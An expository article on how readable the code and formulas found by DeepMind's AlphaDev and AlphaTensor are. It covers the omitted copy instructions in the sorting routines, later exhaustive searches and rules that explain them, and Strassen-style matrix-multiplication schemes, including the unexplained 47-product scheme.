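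A decoder has to test the continuation bit and then clear it, which normally takes two instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues explain that AlphaDev's code does both with one addition. After B bytes, it adds −2^(7B) to the register that holds the number so far. The first byte of 300 is 172, so the addition gives 172 − 128 = 44. This clears the bit and sets a flag because the bit was 1.

The flag is the carry flag, which processors of this kind set when code adds a negative number and the equivalent subtraction doesn't need to borrow. It was set here because the register held at least 128, and any smaller value would have required a borrow.

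The trick leaves the wrong value in the register when the continuation bit is 0. After the second byte, the register holds 44 + 2 × 128 = 300, and the next addition subtracts 16,384, which leaves −16,084. The program must have saved the 300 somewhere or must add the 16,384 back. Mankowitz and colleagues write that later instructions use the flag, but they don't show those instructions, so a reader has to guess how the program recovers the 300.

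The whole decoder has 27 instructions and no jumps, compared with 31 instructions in the human-designed version. It ran about three times as fast on inputs with a single value. AlphaDev checked it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. These tests don't prove the decoder correct, because the format can represent billions of numbers, whereas 13 tests are enough to prove that a routine sorts three numbers correctly.

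### Longer but faster

AlphaDev's shortest programs weren't always its fastest. On a programming-competition problem called Buttons, it found a 29-instruction program that took about 12% less time than a human-written one with 13 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues explain that the longer program replaces slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. They don't print the program or say what the additions compute.

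They also measured the correlation between length and running time in the programs from one of their searches. For programs without jumps that sort three to seven numbers, it was at least 0.98, so shorter programs were almost always faster. For programs with jumps, it was 0.65 for sorting up to three numbers, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. They therefore trained AlphaDev on measured time for the variable sorts. The resulting programs ran 4% to 6% faster than the human-designed ones, a much smaller gain than the difference in length would suggest.

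Even without jumps, the correlation is a poor guide to the effect of a single instruction. Removing the copy didn't change the number of cycles the fragment took on zeux's processor. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor can copy between registers by relabeling them, so the copy takes almost no time. Neri wrote an ordinary C++ function that sorts three numbers. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran 6% to 29% faster in Neri's tests.

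When a search has shortened a program as far as it can, the result should depend on every remaining instruction. A search that rewards speed may include an instruction only because the processor handles it well, and a reader then needs facts about the processor that aren't in the code to explain it.

### Comparison with random search

Mankowitz and colleagues also adapted STOKE's method to their sorting problems, as AlphaDev-S, and gave it at least as much time and computing power as AlphaDev. Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev-S failed to find the best program for any of the fixed sorts and found no solution for the variable ones. In the worst case, AlphaDev tried 12 million programs and AlphaDev-S tried 31 trillion, more than two million times as many.

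One reason is probably that random changes rarely turn a nearly correct sorting program into a correct one. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that the random search stayed close to where it started, whereas AlphaDev's prediction of how a game would end helped it get past regions of incorrect programs. AlphaDev also needed to measure the speed of only a tiny share of its programs, less than 0.002%, because its neural network estimated the rest. AlphaDev-S couldn't optimize for speed directly, so it searched for short programs, and the researchers then timed the correct ones.

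Once AlphaDev-S started from a sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five numbers in less time. The best programs resemble ordinary sorting networks closely enough for random edits to reach them. A reader can also start from the network and compare it with the new program to find what is missing.

AlphaDev found faster variable sorts, which use jumps, than AlphaDev-S did, even though AlphaDev started from nothing and AlphaDev-S started from a good program. The sort for up to four numbers may show why. Turning three separate networks into one shared routine means changing many instructions at once, and most of the programs in between would be wrong.

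### Programs without an explanation

The paper and its supplement explain only two pieces of AlphaDev's code instruction by instruction: the last two comparators for sorting three numbers and the three comparators from the eight-number program. They also explain the four-number plan and the VarInt addition, but not the full programs that contain them.

The supplement lists 12 complete programs for sorting three, four and five numbers, with 17 to 45 instructions, but barely explains how they work. Mankowitz and colleagues do mention that the 18- and 19-instruction programs for three numbers contain one and two extra copies, respectively, which are easy to spot. The 18-instruction program copies a value into a register that it never uses again. The 19-instruction program loads a number and overwrites it in the next step, then loads another just before the end and never uses it. A reader can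 cross out these extra instructions, so the longer programs are no harder to explain.

The 42-instruction program for five numbers saves four instructions, but neither the paper nor the supplement identifies them. Tracing the program shows that it has the usual nine comparators, and that the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth each omit one copy instruction. The eighth must leave the larger of two values, M and N, in register ecx, which already holds the larger of the first two inputs. M is the largest of the last three inputs, and N is either the larger of the first two or a number no greater than M. If M is at least N, the program copies M into ecx. Otherwise, N must be the larger of the first two inputs, so it is already in ecx and doesn't need to be copied.

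This is the same kind of argument as for the swap move, but a reader has to know where three earlier values came from. The fifth and sixth comparators are harder because the sixth begins before the result of the fifth is where a reader would expect it, so the two make sense only together. Still, the whole explanation is a standard network and four short arguments. The program is two and a half times as long as the 17-instruction one and needs perhaps four or five times as much explanation.

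The listings for four numbers contain an error that tracing the instructions alone wouldn't reveal. Each program sits inside a C++ function that has to declare which registers the program overwrites. All four programs overwrite r10d, but none of the declarations includes it. If the compiler were keeping another value there, that value would be lost. The numbers would still be sorted correctly, so a test that checks only the output could miss the error.

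Even less has been published about the longer routines. The programs for six, seven and eight numbers appear in neither the paper nor the supplement, and nobody at DeepMind has published an explanation of their instructions, apart from the copy move. The same is true of the variable sorts for up to three and up to five numbers. For up to four, there is a diagram of the plan. Google DeepMind released versions of all these programs with tests, but the released variable sorts have 25, 57 and 80 instructions instead of the 21, 37 and 63 reported in the paper. They are probably the versions that AlphaDev optimized for speed. The repository doesn't list the shortest variable sorts, which would be the best test of whether people can read such code.

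The researchers may have understood the programs even where they published no explanation. They translated the programs for three, four and five numbers into C++ for a standard library, and could hardly have done so without tracing them. For five numbers, they chose a version with 43 instructions because it gave more efficient C++ code. A paper in *Nature* also has little room for 91 instructions of assembly. But the explanations become less detailed as the programs get longer. The only idea that covers most of a longer program is the plan for four numbers, which describes the program's overall layout and not its instructions.

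People can use AlphaDev's routines without knowing why the missing copies were unnecessary. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) built the routines into merge sort and quicksort as finished parts and measured the results. On lists of 10,000 numbers already in order, quicksort with the routines for three to five numbers ran 1.5 times as fast as the classical version.

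## Later analyses of the small sorting routines

Mankowitz and colleagues justified leaving out two of the copy instructions that AlphaDev omitted, using a separate formula for each. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp analyzed the rest of AlphaDev's fixed-length solutions and found that both formulas are cases of one rule. They could then apply that rule to networks AlphaDev never tried.

### One rule for the missing copies

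In the swap move, one comparator orders A and C, and the next orders min(A, C) and B without first copying min(A, C) over the old A. Skipping the copy causes an error only if C is smaller than A, so that the old A differs from min(A, C), and also smaller than B, so that the program keeps the wrong value. A comparator can therefore skip its copy if no input makes C smaller than both A and B.

In the routine for three numbers, an earlier comparator ensures that C is at least B, which is enough to meet the condition that C be at least min(A, B). Mankowitz and colleagues required the same condition for the copy move, but with different letters, so that D must be at least min(A, C).

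Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's software goes through a sorting network one comparator at a time and records that one output is the minimum of the comparator's inputs, the other is the maximum, and the first is no larger than the second. At each comparator, it uses a solver to check whether any numbers that satisfy all these facts would make the copy necessary. If none would, it deletes the copy.

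Zeros and ones are enough to answer this question, although they weren't enough to test AlphaDev's programs in general. If some set of numbers makes the copy necessary, min(A, C) is less than A. When every number up to min(A, C) becomes 0 and every larger one becomes 1, all the recorded minimums, maximums and orderings still hold. The copy is still necessary, because min(A, C) is now 0 and A is 1. This allowed Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp to use a solver for yes-or-no variables, which was at least ten times as fast on larger networks.

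### Sorting five numbers by insertion

The table illustrates the rule by tracing the input 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 through the nine comparators of the standard network for five numbers.

| Comparator | Positions it orders | Numbers afterwards | Needs its copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 5 3 1 2 | yes |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 4 5 3 1 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 5 2 1 3 | yes |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 4 5 1 2 3 | no |
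| 5 | 2 and 5 | 4 3 1 2 5 | yes |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | 2 3 1 4 5 | yes |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | 1 3 2 4 5 | no |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 5 | yes |
| 9 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | no |

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp present the ninth comparator as a hard case because the solver's proof uses facts from five earlier comparators. They warn that software looking for a fixed arrangement of comparators would miss this case.

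A person can reach this result faster by reading the comparators in pairs. Comparators 3 and 4 insert one number into a sorted pair, as do 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. Each insertion compares the new number first with the larger member of the pair and then with the smaller, as in the three-number routine, so the second comparator never needs its copy. The reader then only has to check that each pair is sorted. Comparator 2 sorts the first pair. The other two insertions both use positions 3 and 4, which comparator 4 puts in order. Comparators 6 and 7 leave them in order because an insertion produces a sorted result.

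The C++ code that DeepMind contributed to a standard library has the same structure. In Justine's C translation, the five-number sort consists of three ordinary compare-and-swaps and three calls to a function that inserts a number into a sorted pair. Justine observes that the compiled version for ARM processors uses 11 registers, more than most people can keep in mind, and that the named function makes the code manageable.

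The rule also suggests why AlphaDev saved nothing on four numbers. The standard network for four has five comparators, and none of them completes an insertion into a sorted pair. Sorting three numbers and then inserting the fourth would save three copies, but it takes six comparators. Excluding memory reads and writes, that comes to 21 instructions, compared with 20 for the standard network.

### How far the rule extends

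For two to eight numbers, the rule removes as many instructions as AlphaDev did, with two exceptions. For five numbers, it removes three to AlphaDev's four, because AlphaDev also reused a register loaded directly from memory, a kind of reuse the software doesn't consider. For seven numbers, it removes four to AlphaDev's two, so a rule that people extracted from AlphaDev's output produced a shorter program than AlphaDev found.

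Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then applied the rule to networks for up to 128 numbers, built by Kenneth Batcher's standard 1968 method. The number of removable copies grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The network for 32 numbers has at least 17 removable copies among its 828 instructions, which include memory access and implement 191 comparators, so the saving is about 2%. The shorter programs also need more registers, because they must keep old values until a later comparator uses them.

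One of their experiments indicates roughly how much earlier code a reader would need to know. To save time, they limited the solver to a fraction of the comparators before the one being checked. An eighth was enough to find every removable copy. With a sixteenth, the software missed a third of them, and with a thirty-second it missed two-thirds. Near the end of the network for 128 numbers, an eighth is about 180 comparators. The general rule is just as short for a longer program, but the reason it applies at a particular place may be longer. The software can draw a diagram of the comparators involved in each removal, though for the longer networks people have mostly left that reasoning to the solver.

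They also checked whether any other register could supply the missing value, in networks for up to 64 numbers. The search with zeros and ones often found a candidate, but the slower solver for whole numbers ruled it out every time. In these networks, the rule seems to account for every copy that reusing a register can eliminate. The rule doesn't cover AlphaDev's variable sorts, which also save instructions by sharing code.

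### The same shortcut with other instructions

The copies exist only because a conditional move on these processors overwrites one of its inputs. ARM processors have an instruction that chooses between two registers and writes the result to a third. Justine's ARM version of the three-number sort therefore has no copies for AlphaDev's shortcut to remove.

Ullrich and Hack also searched for sorting programs built from instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly. A compare-and-swap then takes three instructions: a copy, a minimum and a maximum. The standard network for three numbers takes nine instructions, and they found a program that takes eight. The table shows the eight-instruction program sorting 5, 7 and 2, which start in registers a, b and c, with s as a spare register.

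| Instruction | a | b | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy b into s | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| s = min(s, c) | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| c = max(c, b) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| copy c into b | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| b = min(b, a) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| c = max(c, a) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| b = max(b, s) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| a = min(a, s) | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The last instruction takes the smaller of two values, the original a and the smaller of b and c, which gives the smallest of all three. A standard network would first copy the current b into a. This is AlphaDev's shortcut again, but it hardly needs explaining here because a reader can write a formula beside every line without keeping track of flags. The program is also faster, taking 4.57 milliseconds in Ullrich and Hack's benchmark, compared with 5.80 for the best program with conditional moves. The search again saved nothing for four numbers, and it saved one instruction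 out of 27 for five.

### A lookup table instead of swaps

Neri wrote programs for the same problem and was free to choose other instructions. The 14-instruction program orders the first two numbers and then compares the second with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps them and jumps back to the start. It is short because it uses the same compare-and-swap twice.

The 15-instruction program has no jumps and never swaps anything. It compares the inputs a, b and c in pairs, testing whether b < a, c < b and c < a. The results form a three-bit number, which the program uses to look up where each input belongs.

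| b < a | c < b | c < a | a goes to | b goes to | c goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| no | no | yes | impossible | | |
| no | yes | no | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| no | yes | yes | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| yes | no | no | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| yes | no | yes | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| yes | yes | no | impossible | | |
| yes | yes | yes | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

With 9, 2 and 7, the answers are yes, no and yes, so 9 goes last, 2 first and 7 in the middle. Two of the eight combinations of answers are contradictory, so the program never reads their entries, which Neri fills with 9s.

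This idea extends easily to n numbers. The program needs n reads, two instructions for each pair, and two more to look up and store each number, which makes n² + 2n in total. That is 24 instructions for four numbers and 35 for five, compared with AlphaDev's 28 and 42. But the table grows from 24 bytes for three numbers to 256 for four and 5,120 for five, and for eight it would take up two gigabytes.

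The printed program is clear, but it has a fault. It is written for signed integers, yet it takes its three comparison results from the carry flag, which gives the result of an unsigned comparison. An unsigned comparison treats −1 as 4,294,967,295, so the program sorts −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1. Neri's comments describe each step as an ordinary comparison, so a reader who follows the comments instead of the instructions will miss the error. A test of all 13 ordering patterns will also miss it if the test uses only positive numbers.

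The C++ function that beat AlphaDev in Neri's tests is much less unusual. It is the standard sorting network, with all three copies in place, written so that the compiler produces conditional moves. Neri timed each routine on 32,768 randomly chosen ordering patterns and subtracted the time needed to step through the list of patterns. The function's lead ranged from 6% to 29%, depending on the compiler and processor.

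Ullrich and Hack got different results. When they timed the routines alone, AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds and Neri's best routine took 7.1. Inside a quicksort and a mergesort, Neri's was faster. In the mergesort, it was the fastest of more than 5,600 routines, but only by about 0.2%, which Ullrich and Hack don't consider significant. The instruction counts of Neri's best routine match those of the lookup program.

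### Searching for every shortest program

A search usually returns one program, which isn't enough to tell whether that program is typical. Ullrich and Hack, who presented their work at a compiler conference in March 2025, set out to find all of the shortest programs. They assumed that the numbers were already in registers, which removes six instructions from a program that sorts three numbers and shortens AlphaDev's from 17 to 11.

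Their method is a version of A*, a standard algorithm that always continues from the most promising partial solution. It runs each unfinished program on every ordering of the inputs at once. Three numbers have six orderings. A compare-and-swap of the last two numbers leaves three different arrangements, the next compare-and-swap leaves two, and the third leaves only the sorted one. The search prioritizes programs with few arrangements left.

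Several kinds of pruning keep the search manageable without losing the minimum length:

- If two unfinished programs leave the same values in the registers for every ordering, the search keeps only one.
- If a program has overwritten the last copy of a number, as when 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 2, 3, the search drops it.
- Before starting, the search works out how many instructions each single arrangement needs. It drops a program if any arrangement needs more than the program has left.
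- It compares two registers in only one order, since the other order just reverses the flags.

Two further shortcuts are riskier. One considers only instructions that would start a shortest solution for at least one arrangement. The other drops a program if it has more than k times as many arrangements left as the best program one instruction shorter. Setting k = 2 keeps all the shortest programs for sorting three numbers, but k = 1 removes most of them.

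With the risky shortcuts switched on, Ullrich and Hack's search found programs that sort three, four and five numbers in 97 milliseconds, 2.4 seconds and 11 minutes, respectively, on a notebook with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaDev had taken 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours, using 16 cores of Google's specialized AI chips for training and another 512 processes to play the game. But Ullrich and Hack's pruning relies on knowing that the task is sorting, and their advantage shrinks as the programs have more numbers to sort. They examined about 7,000 partial programs for three numbers, compared with AlphaDev's 400,000, but both examined about 6 million for five.

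### What the complete list contains

There are 5,602 programs of 11 instructions on the list for three numbers. A constraint solver, which works quite differently, produced the same total.

Most of these programs are variations on a few others. Ullrich and Hack found only 23 different combinations of commands among them, and attribute much of the remaining variation to renamed registers and reordered instructions. The number of combinations is not the number of distinct ideas, because reversing a comparison turns "if less" into "if greater" without changing how the program works, and two programs with the same commands could use them differently.

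They didn't report how many of the programs fit the known explanation, but their timings give some clues. The table leaves out the instructions that access memory.

| Three-number program | Comparisons | Copies | Conditional moves | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest on the list | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary C++ code using a library swap | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| AlphaDev | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.7 |
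| Neri's C++ function | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Slowest on the list | 3 | 0 | 8 | 10.9 |

The fastest program has the same instruction counts as AlphaDev's, which are those of a standard network minus one copy instruction. The only program that Ullrich and Hack print in full also has these counts. Its last step compares the original value of A with B, whereas the version in AlphaDev's paper compares min(A, C) with B. Both work because B is no larger than C, so the same explanation applies to both with a small adjustment.

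The slowest program has no copies, so "a standard network minus one copy" doesn't describe it. But a program with the same instruction counts is easy to derive from AlphaDev's routine by replacing each of the two remaining copies with a conditional move that saves a number only when the program is about to overwrite it. The known explanation therefore probably covers much of the list, but nobody has classified all 5,602 programs by how they work.

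AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th for speed, so it was faster than most but not exceptional. The slowest program took almost twice as long as the fastest, although both have 11 instructions. A search that stops at the first shortest program could return either. The result also depends on the search settings. With k = 1, the search finds only 222 of the 5,602 programs, those that put the numbers in order most steadily. These are probably closer to ordinary sorting networks than the rest, and so easier to read.

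The list also includes programs that fail when some of the numbers are equal. Ullrich and Hack tested only distinct numbers and allowed only "if less" and "if greater" moves. The "if greater" version of AlphaDev's routine passes those tests, so a complete list must contain it, although it mishandles 9, 2, 2. The version without copies fails on 7, 5, 7. When the two numbers in its second comparator are equal, it puts neither in the spare register, and the next comparison uses the register's old value. So 5,602 is the number of shortest programs that sort three different numbers, and an unknown share of them fail on ties. The program that Ullrich and Hack print handles ties correctly.

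### Four numbers and beyond

Ullrich and Hack proved that no program of 19 instructions can sort four numbers, using a two-week search with the risky cut switched off. Ties don't affect this result, since a program that can't sort four different numbers can't sort every input. AlphaDev didn't improve on the standard network, which needs 20 instructions, because no shorter program exists, at least among those built from copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack's figures for the size of the search assume one spare register, so the proof may not cover programs with more.

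Ullrich and Hack could not list all the programs that sort four numbers. With k = 1, a search of more than a week found 2,233,360 programs of 20 instructions, with 63 combinations of commands. The same setting kept only 4% of the three-number programs. If it kept a similar share here, the full list would have more than 50 million programs. Timing all 2.2 million was too much work, so they picked 4,000 that they expected to be fast. The fastest of these took 9.4 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's took 10.4.

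For five numbers, there are about 10⁷¹ possible programs of the likely minimum length, and a correct one must sort all 120 orderings. Ullrich and Hack found programs with 33 instructions but couldn't prove that these were the shortest. AlphaDev had already found a shorter one, if instructions that read or write memory are left out. Its program has 42 instructions, and at least ten of them read or write memory, which leaves at most 32. AlphaDev could delay reading a number until the program needed it, which kept a register free and may explain the difference. Six numbers have 720 orderings, which Ullrich and Hack found too many to check in practice.

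## AlphaTensor's matrix-multiplication schemes

Sorting programs take longer to check as they handle more numbers. Matrix multiplication doesn't have this problem, so it shows more clearly whether longer results are harder to understand. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, the year before AlphaDev, searched for ways to multiply small matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. Its results are lists of formulas with no registers or flags, so a reader only has to follow the algebra.

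### Strassen's seven products

Number the entries of a 2 by 2 matrix row by row, so that a1 and a2 are in the first row and a3 and a4 in the second. Multiplying matrix a by matrix b gives four outputs:

- c1 = a1b1 + a2b3
- c2 = a1b2 + a2b4
- c3 = a3b1 + a4b3
- c4 = a3b2 + a4b4

This takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method is a multiplication scheme, in which each product is a sum of entries from a times a sum of entries from b, and each output adds or subtracts some of the products. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), the paper on AlphaTensor, gives the scheme both as formulas and as three tables of coefficients. The last three columns below are those tables.

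| Product | Formula | a1 a2 a3 a4 | b1 b2 b3 b4 | c1 c2 c3 c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |
| m2 | (a3 + a4)b1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 −1 |
| m3 | a1(b2 − b4) | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 −1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| m4 | a4(b3 − b1) | 0 0 0 1 | −1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| m5 | (a1 + a2)b4 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | −1 1 0 0 |
| m6 | (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2) | −1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
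| m7 | (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4) | 0 1 0 −1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |

Each row has 12 coefficients, so the whole scheme has 84. The last column shows where each product goes. For example, the scheme adds m2 to c3 and subtracts it from c4.

To check an output, a reader multiplies out the brackets. For example, c2 is m3 + m5, which expands to a1b2 − a1b4 + a1b4 + a2b4. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a1b2 + a2b4, as required. The four products in c1 expand to 12 terms, of which ten cancel. Mathematicians have found geometric reasons why seven products are enough, but a reader doesn't need them to check the scheme.

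Strassen's scheme uses one fewer multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. The scheme works on matrices because it never reverses the order of a and b in a product. Treating each 4 by 4 matrix as four 2 by 2 blocks and using the scheme at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the ordinary 64.

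### A game of emptying an array

AlphaTensor represents matrix multiplication as a tensor, here a three-dimensional array with one cell for every combination of an entry of matrix a, an entry of matrix b and an entry of the output. A cell holds 1 if the product of the two input entries is a term in the sum for that output entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 by 2 matrices, the array has 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1.

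Each product in a scheme has an array of the same shape as the task's. The array for Strassen's m3 has 1 in the cells for a1b2 in c2 and c4, and −1 in the cells for a1b4 in the same outputs. A scheme is correct if its products' arrays add up to the task's array.

Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a single-player game. The player starts with the array for the task. On each move, the player chooses a product and the outputs it goes to, then subtracts the corresponding array. The game ends when every cell is 0. The player loses one point per move, so the scheme with the fewest products scores best. A player who runs out of moves gets a further penalty based on what is left in the array. Any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct scheme, because the subtracted arrays add up to the starting array.

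The ordinary method clears one cell per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's seven moves, played in the order of the table, leave 12, 12, 12, 10, 8, 4 and 0 nonzero cells. After five moves the array has eight nonzero cells, as many as at the start, so a player who always tried to empty cells would miss the scheme. A reader also can't judge the early products on their own, because most of what they contribute has to cancel later.

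For 4 by 4 matrices whose entries are only 0 or 1, a move sets 48 coefficients, which allows about 281 trillion choices. Like AlphaDev, AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate how the game will end. Few good schemes existed to train it on, but it is easy to make an array with a known solution by adding up randomly chosen products. The researchers made 5 million such examples. They also let AlphaTensor play in many different coordinate systems, because a solution in one translates into a solution in the others.

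In one experiment on ordinary 4 by 4 matrices, the system needed both methods to find schemes with 49 products. Without the random examples it got no lower than 64, the number the standard method needs, and without the changes of coordinates it got no lower than 58.

### The records of 2022

AlphaTensor's best-known result multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous best method, Strassen's scheme applied twice, used 49. For 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the number of products from 98 to 96.

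In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 products instead of the previous best of 80. It lowered the record by one product for each of two other sizes and matched the record for most small sizes. Fawzi and colleagues then combined small schemes into larger ones, which improved on the best known results for more than 70 sizes up to 12 by 12.

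The rank of a task is the smallest number of products it requires. A scheme gives only an upper bound on the rank, because a shorter one may exist. In 2022 nobody knew the rank even for 3 by 3 matrices, for which the best known scheme had 23 products. Some of AlphaTensor's records have since been beaten, and the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* now gives a scheme with 48 products for 4 by 4 matrices. The bound of 76 lasted longer. In 2025, the searches in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* still found no shorter scheme for that size in ordinary arithmetic.

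### From 84 coefficients to 4,940

The number of coefficients grows faster than the number of products, because larger matrices also make each product longer.

| Matrices | Products | Coefficients per product | Total coefficients | Cells to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 7 | 12 | 84 | 64 |
| 3 by 3 | 23 | 27 | 621 | 729 |
| 4 by 4, modulo 2 | 47 | 48 | 2,256 | 4,096 |
| 4 by 5 times 5 by 5 | 76 | 65 | 4,940 | 10,000 |

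To check a cell, a computer multiplies three coefficients for each product and adds the results. The 76-product scheme has 10,000 cells, so checking it takes 760,000 small calculations. A computer can do these very quickly, and a person could do any one of them by hand. The same method works for longer schemes and doesn't need a solver. Because the check is algebraic, it covers every possible input.

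### A pattern that people extended

Fawzi and colleagues also used AlphaTensor on a related task, multiplying an n × n skew-symmetric matrix by a list of n numbers, and explained the result. In a skew-symmetric matrix, every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so the diagonal entries are 0 and a21 = −a12, where the digits give the row and column. The direct method takes n(n − 1) multiplications.

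AlphaTensor solved the cases from n = 3 to n = 6 and found many solutions with the same number of products. The researchers noticed that in many of these solutions, one side of every product was a single entry. If that was a matrix entry aij, the other side involved only bi and bj. If it was bi, the other side involved only matrix entries that the ordinary method multiplies by bi. They guessed that products of these two kinds would be enough for every n, and then proved it.

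The idea is to use one product for two outputs. The output ci needs aij × bj, and cj needs aji × bi. Since aji = −aij, the single product

wij = aij × (bj − bi)

equals aij × bj + aji × bi, which contains both terms. The method adds wij to both outputs. Each output ci then contains some unwanted terms, but all of them are multiples of bi. One more product, qi, which is bi times the sum of column i of the matrix, removes them all.

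There is one w for each pair of rows and one q for each row, which makes n(n + 1)/2 products. The method can find the last w without a multiplication. The sum of all the w's equals the sum of all the q's, because each contains every product of a matrix entry and its matching number exactly once. Subtracting the other w's from the sum of the q's therefore gives the last w, which leaves (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 products.

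For n = 3, that is five products instead of six. The example below uses a12 = 2, a13 = 3 and a23 = 4, and the list 1, 5, 2.

| Product | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w12 | 2 × (5 − 1) | 8 |
| w13 | 3 × (2 − 1) | 3 |
| q1 | 1 × (−2 − 3) | −5 |
| q2 | 5 × (2 − 4) | −10 |
| q3 | 2 × (3 + 4) | 14 |

The q's add up to −1, so w23 is −1 − 8 − 3 = −12. The first output is w12 + w13 − q1 = 16, the second is w12 + w23 − q2 = 6, and the third is w13 + w23 − q3 = −23. Direct multiplication gives the same answers. For example, the first output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16.

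For n = 10, there are 45 pairs, so the method uses 44 w's and 10 q's, or 54 products instead of 90. The scheme's tables contain 3,510 coefficients, compared with 2,256 for the 47-product scheme, but its explanation is the same length as the one for n = 3.

Knowing the idea also helps a reader repair a mistake in the published step-by-step method. The sum in the last line includes every w, but it should leave out those involving row n. In the example, this mistake gives −14 for the third output instead of −23. The sum also uses the one w that the method never calculates. The proof in the supplement has the correct formula.

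Fawzi and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they read another result. The task was circular convolution, a way of combining two lists of n numbers, in arithmetic modulo 17. For n = 4, AlphaTensor returned tables containing the numbers 1, 4, 13 and 16 in no obvious order. The researchers rearranged the columns to make the tables symmetric and noticed that all four numbers are powers of 4 modulo 17. Writing them as powers gave a simple formula for each cell, and this was the formula for the discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool for this task. They had chosen the task to see whether AlphaTensor would rediscover this transform, so they knew what to look for. They had no known answer to compare with for the skew-symmetric matrix.

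### Forty-seven products without a reason

Fawzi and colleagues print all the products and sums of the 47-product scheme. They note in the caption that it beats Strassen's 49, but neither the paper nor the supplement explains why fewer products are enough.

AlphaTensor's 47-product schemes work modulo 2, where 1 and −1 are the same, so a 1 in the tables might stand for either. A solver proved that no choice of signs turns any of these schemes into one for ordinary numbers. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) reports a similar failure for more than 100,000 other 47-product schemes, none of which could be extended even to arithmetic modulo 4. These results rule out one simple explanation of AlphaTensor's schemes, that they are ordinary ones with the signs removed, but don't provide another explanation.

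When AlphaTensor trained only on 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2, it found nothing better than 49 products. It reached 47 when it trained on all sizes up to 5 by 5. Fawzi and colleagues then gave an untrained copy the solutions for two smaller tasks, 3 by 3 times 3 by 4 and 3 by 4 times 4 by 4. This copy quickly found 47-product schemes, but copies given solutions to only one of these tasks did not. The larger scheme may therefore share some structure with the smaller ones, and a person looking for an explanation could start there. The researchers don't say what the shared structure might be.

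Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) published a second 47-product scheme in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*. The title names AlphaTensor's scheme after the initials of its 13 authors. The paper prints the new scheme as 47 rows of zeros and ones, with three 4 by 4 grids in each row. It isn't equivalent to AlphaTensor's, but it gives a good sense of what reading such a scheme is like.

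Take the entry b32 and the output c32. The only term containing b32 that belongs in this output is a33 × b32. Four of the 47 products put b32 into c32, each multiplied by a different sum:

| Product | What multiplies b32 |
|---|---|
| 6 | a22 + a32 + a42 |
| 11 | a22 + a23 + a32 + a33 + a42 + a43 |
| 20 | a13 + a22 + a23 + a32 + a42 |
| 36 | a13 + a22 + a32 + a42 + a43 |

Every entry except a33 appears two or four times and so cancels modulo 2, leaving a33 × b32. Product 11 also contributes to c33 and c34, neither of which should contain b32. In c33, cancelling every term that contains b32 takes seven products.

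A full check consists of 256 small sums like this one. Of these, 64 leave a single entry and the other 192 leave nothing. A person could work through them all in a day or two and be certain that the scheme is correct, but would still not know why 47 products are enough or how to do the same for a larger matrix.

The length of the tables can't be the main obstacle. Strassen's scheme applied twice has 2,352 coefficients, slightly more than the 47-product scheme, yet anyone who understands the 2 by 2 case can explain it in a sentence. The 3,510 coefficients for the skew-symmetric matrix also follow from a short rule. Fawzi and colleagues could compare several small skew-symmetric cases, all solved in the same way, but they had no such series for the 47-product scheme.

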